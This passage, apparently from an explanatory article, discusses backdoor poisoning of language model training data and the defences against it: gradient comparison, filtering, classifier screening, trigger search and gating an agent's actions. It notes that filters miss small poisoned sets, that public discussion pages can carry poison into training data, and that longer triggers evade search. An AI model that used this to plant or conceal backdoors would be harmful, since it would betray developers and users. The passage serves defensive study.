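Guarantees about the final loss have a similar limitation. A theorem guaranteeing that training reaches a low loss on honest data can hold for both poisoned and clean models, because honest data almost never contain the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

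Comparing the gradients of individual documents instead of workers would make a poisoned document easier to isolate, but the gradients of 600 documents would take up about 16 TB for this model at 2 bytes per number. A stricter filter would also discard clean documents with unusual gradients, such as those in rare languages.

### Defences outside the aggregation rule

Developers can try to remove poisoned text before training, but when an attack needs only a few hundred documents regardless of model size, a filter can miss very few. If an attacker publishes 10,000 documents and 100 are too few to work, the filter has to catch 99% of them. Web crawling and data selection may also exclude some of the attacker's documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating whether malicious content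 survives these steps. It concludes that attackers could get text into training data by posting it through public discussion pages.

Screening data with the same classifier adds proportionally less computation as models grow. A classifier with 100 million parameters needs about 200 million operations to process a token, while training a 13-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 78 billion, so screening would add about 0.3%. But it may miss examples that look harmless, and Clarke and colleagues' results mean that training a test model on suspicious data alone can fail to reveal a backdoor.

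After training, developers can search a model for triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested candidate words on models with backdoors and found the planted single-token trigger in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Many other words made models misbehave too, so a word's high success rate did not prove that somebody had planted it. The search is harder when the trigger is a longer phrase or a general pattern.

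Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. An operator can give the agent few permissions, restrict which commands it may use and require a person to approve risky ones. These measures do not require finding the poisoned documents or knowing the trigger, but they cannot stop a backdoor that does harm through the text the model writes.
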